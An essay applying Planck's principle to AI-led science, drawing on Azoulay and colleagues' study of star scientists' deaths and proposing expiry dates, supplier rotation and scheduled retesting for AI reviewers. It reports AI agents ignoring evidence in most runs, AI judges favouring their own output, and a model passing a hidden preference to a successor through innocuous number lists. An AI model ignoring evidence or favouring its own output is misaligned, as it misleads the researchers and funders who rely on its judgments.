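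For each paper that one of these stars had led in the last five years of life, Azoulay and colleagues used software to find the papers most similar to it in keywords, title and abstract. They counted each group, usually several dozen papers, as a subfield. They then compared the 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 subfields built the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. They matched the two sets of stars' papers on journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age.

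After a star scientist died, the number of papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100, they would write about 9 instead of 11, and everyone else would write about 97 instead of 89. The overall increase of about 5% could be chance, but the change in who wrote the papers is clear. NIH grants shifted the same way.

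The new papers were also unusually successful. The number of outsiders' papers in the top 1% by citations rose by 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, not from the star's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions, but with more recent ideas and references from elsewhere. Their papers mostly added to earlier work without overturning it.

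Few of the stars held positions that would have let them block outsiders' funding or publications. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH review panel, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure. In support of this, outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only about 4% after the death of a less cited one. Former co-authors may have kept some newcomers out after a star died. Where more of them sat on NIH panels, there was no sign of an increase in outsiders' papers, although that estimate is imprecise.

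This is good evidence that eminent scientists can discourage newcomers, but weak evidence for making them retire. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small for older ones. The newcomers also didn't publish more in total, so their new work replaced work they would have done on other topics. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, partly because a dominant figure may help a young field settle on shared methods.

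Newcomers can sometimes advance without established researchers leaving. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning after 2012. Those who had been most successful adapted more slowly. Researchers who stuck closely to their earlier work published more papers, but after 2012 those papers had less impact, which created openings for people of lower status. It probably helped that the image-recognition model AlexNet had clearly won a public test. Supporters of deep learning also founded their own conference in 2013, which became one of the top three in machine learning within a few years.

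### Which kinds of influence AI could have

Eminent scientists seem to hold a field in four ways, and AI could reproduce each of them to a different degree.

| Source of influence | Evidence among scientists | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Age explained little of who accepted Darwin, though it mattered more in some other disputes | A model may keep the view it learned in training, and every copy has the same view |
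| Control of grants and journals | Few stars had it when they died | One model could review for many funders and journals at once |
| Deterrence of newcomers | The likeliest reason why outsiders arrived only after a star's death | People may avoid topics that a company's agents could finish first |
| Loyal successors | Former co-authors may have kept some outsiders away | Developers may train new models on the output of old ones |

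The finding that few star scientists controlled grants or journals is no reason to expect the same of AI. A busy scientist can sit on one or two panels, but a popular model could score most of the proposals in a field.

Deterrence could also get worse. A doctoral student choosing a three-year project has good reason to avoid a question that a company's agents might answer in a week, even if the student would have approached it differently. Owners of AI agents could still send them into any topic, so a topic might attract many newcomers, nearly all of them AI. A funder could test for deterrence much as Azoulay and colleagues did, by comparing how many new people enter a topic before and after a company announces AI results on it, with similar topics as a control group.

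Planck's principle could also work in AI's favor, because a field's best-qualified skeptics would retire while the AI systems they doubted stayed in use. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), senior scientists adopted fewer of AI's ideas than their juniors did. Some of that may be stubbornness, but they also learned their subject before AI could summarize it for them. As they retire, a generation that has always worked with AI will replace them. Jeannot adds that institutions may train fewer scientists if AI does a doctoral student's work in hours, and that the ability to correct AI would then decline.

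### Whether AI systems change their minds

There is a strong case that AI should be easier to correct than people. A model has no reputation, tenure or former students to protect. Jeannot, who criticizes much else about AI-led science, sees an advantage in AI lacking the confirmation biases that make whole communities miss promising directions. Companies also discard obsolete models, often within months, whereas an eminent scientist can dominate a topic for thirty years.

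But an AI system without ambition may still ignore evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs of AI agents on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks only required the agent to carry out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation. Others required it to form and test hypotheses, for example to work out which ions were in a solution. An AI model then labeled each step in the agents' written reasoning with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief.

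Agents obtained evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the runs analyzed. They left a hypothesis untested in 53%, and never changed a belief in 71%. They revised a belief in response to contradicting evidence in only 26%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%. Changing the software around the model made little difference. On the harder tasks, showing an agent the first steps of a successful run did not help, and its results improved only when it saw nearly the whole solution.

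Some of these figures look worse than they are. An agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to change it. Agents ignored evidence most often on the procedural tasks, in 82% of runs, and there may have been little to revise in those tasks. But they still ignored it in 60% of runs on tasks that depended on testing hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues don't report how often human scientists do the same things. They also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the reasoning, and it was one of the three models they tested, along with GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B. All three are well behind today's models, so a laboratory should repeat the test on its own system before relying on these numbers.

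The study also covers only what an agent does within one task. As noted earlier, AI theorists rewrote their theories more than people did, whether or not their predictions had failed. An AI system may therefore ignore evidence in one setting and change its view for no good reason in another. Critics could not count on a good objection making a difference in either case.

### What a new model inherits

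Replacing a model corrects a mistake only if its successor doesn't learn the same one. Developers train new models largely on published text, which still contains claims that researchers have since withdrawn. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small model, to assess 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had other serious problems. None of its 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When they asked whether claims from the retracted papers were true, it answered yes about two-thirds of the time. A newer model that looks up each paper's status should do better, but someone has to instruct it to do so.

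The trouble grows if AI systems also write most of the new literature. Suppose every existing paper on a topic repeats a false claim, and then an experiment refutes it. From that point on, people always get it right, while AI repeats the claim as often as the literature it learned from does. If AI writes a share *a* of new papers, and the literature has grown to *k* times its original size, the share of papers that are still wrong is

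*k*^(*a* − 1).

After a dominant idea is refuted, the literature has to double before half of it is right if people write all the new papers. If AI writes half of them, the literature has to grow fourfold, and if AI writes 90%, it has to grow 1,024-fold. These figures assume that AI only counts papers and never weighs the evidence in them. If AI wrote 90% of new papers but recognized the refutation in half of its own and copied the literature in the rest, the literature would have to grow only about 3.5-fold. Noticing refutations even some of the time therefore makes a large difference. A developer could also label or remove the refuted papers.

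Some experiments suggest that a model can inherit a bias from another model's text even when the text never mentions it. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model also came to prefer owls. This happened when both models had started from the same base model, but generally not otherwise. A preference for owls is not a scientific belief, but the result shows that checking training text for a bias may not reveal whether the text will pass one on.

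Users may also be part of the loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues (2025), suggests that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back, and then learn from the people they have influenced. Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the variety of ideas in real conversations with GPT models after new versions came out. This fits their hypothesis, but a change in who used the models, or what they used them for, could also have caused the drops.

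Successor models differ from their predecessors in many ways, but Queen and Zou found that AI judges' preference for their own output had grown stronger. Of the judges' biases, this is the one most likely to protect an established AI view from its critics.

### Substitutes for retirement

A funder or journal could set an **expiry date** for any AI system that judges research, much as NIH already limits how long its regular reviewers serve. This would help only if the next system judges differently, which a funder can easily check by running the same 200 past proposals through the old system twice and the new one once. If the new system's judgments differ from the old one's no more often than the old one's differ between its two runs, the replacement has changed little. The developer also shouldn't train the new system on the old one's scores. None of this shows that expiry dates improve research,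 and a new system might be worse, so the two should overlap for a few months.

Rotating suppliers would limit the power of any one company and might discourage researchers from tailoring their writing to a particular model. It may do less to increase variety of opinion, because models from different companies can be about as alike as models from the same one. Testing with the same 200 proposals can show whether switching suppliers changes more than an update would.

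A more ambitious substitute is a model **trained on earlier or deliberately different literature**. A team that includes economists at the University of Zurich has already trained small models, called Ranke-4B, only on text from before cutoff dates such as 1913. But an early cutoff removes only the mistakes that came after it. A model trained only on text up to 1953 would not be influenced by Palmer's failure to find stomach bacteria, but it would still attribute ulcers to acid, because nearly everyone did then. It would probably also be less capable, because it would have less training text. Leaving out one disputed claim, along with the work that depends on it, seems more promising. If a model trained this way still reaches the claim from the remaining evidence, the field has some independent support for it. If it doesn't, the claim may be wrong or the model may be too weak, so the developer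 should first test the method on claims that are certainly true.

Reopening settled questions on a schedule has the best evidence, though that evidence comes from medicine, not AI. In 2013 Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established medical practice. Of these, 146 (40%) contradicted the practice and 138 (38%) supported it. Researchers tend to test practices already in doubt, so the failure rate among all established practices is surely lower. Even so, many accepted claims had lasted for years because nobody had tested them properly.

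Suppose a field relies on 500 claims and can afford to retest 25 a year in the laboratory. If it chose them at random without repeats, it would retest each claim once every 20 years. AI could rerun the data analysis behind all 500 every year, and the field could make laboratory tests more likely for claims that failed this check or that many later results depend on. People from neighboring fields should design some of the tests, since outsiders produced the most successful new work in Azoulay and colleagues' study. A fixed schedule also makes it harder for a company to manufacture doubt, because a scheduled retest doesn't imply that the claim is suspect, and nobody with an interest in the result chose the date.
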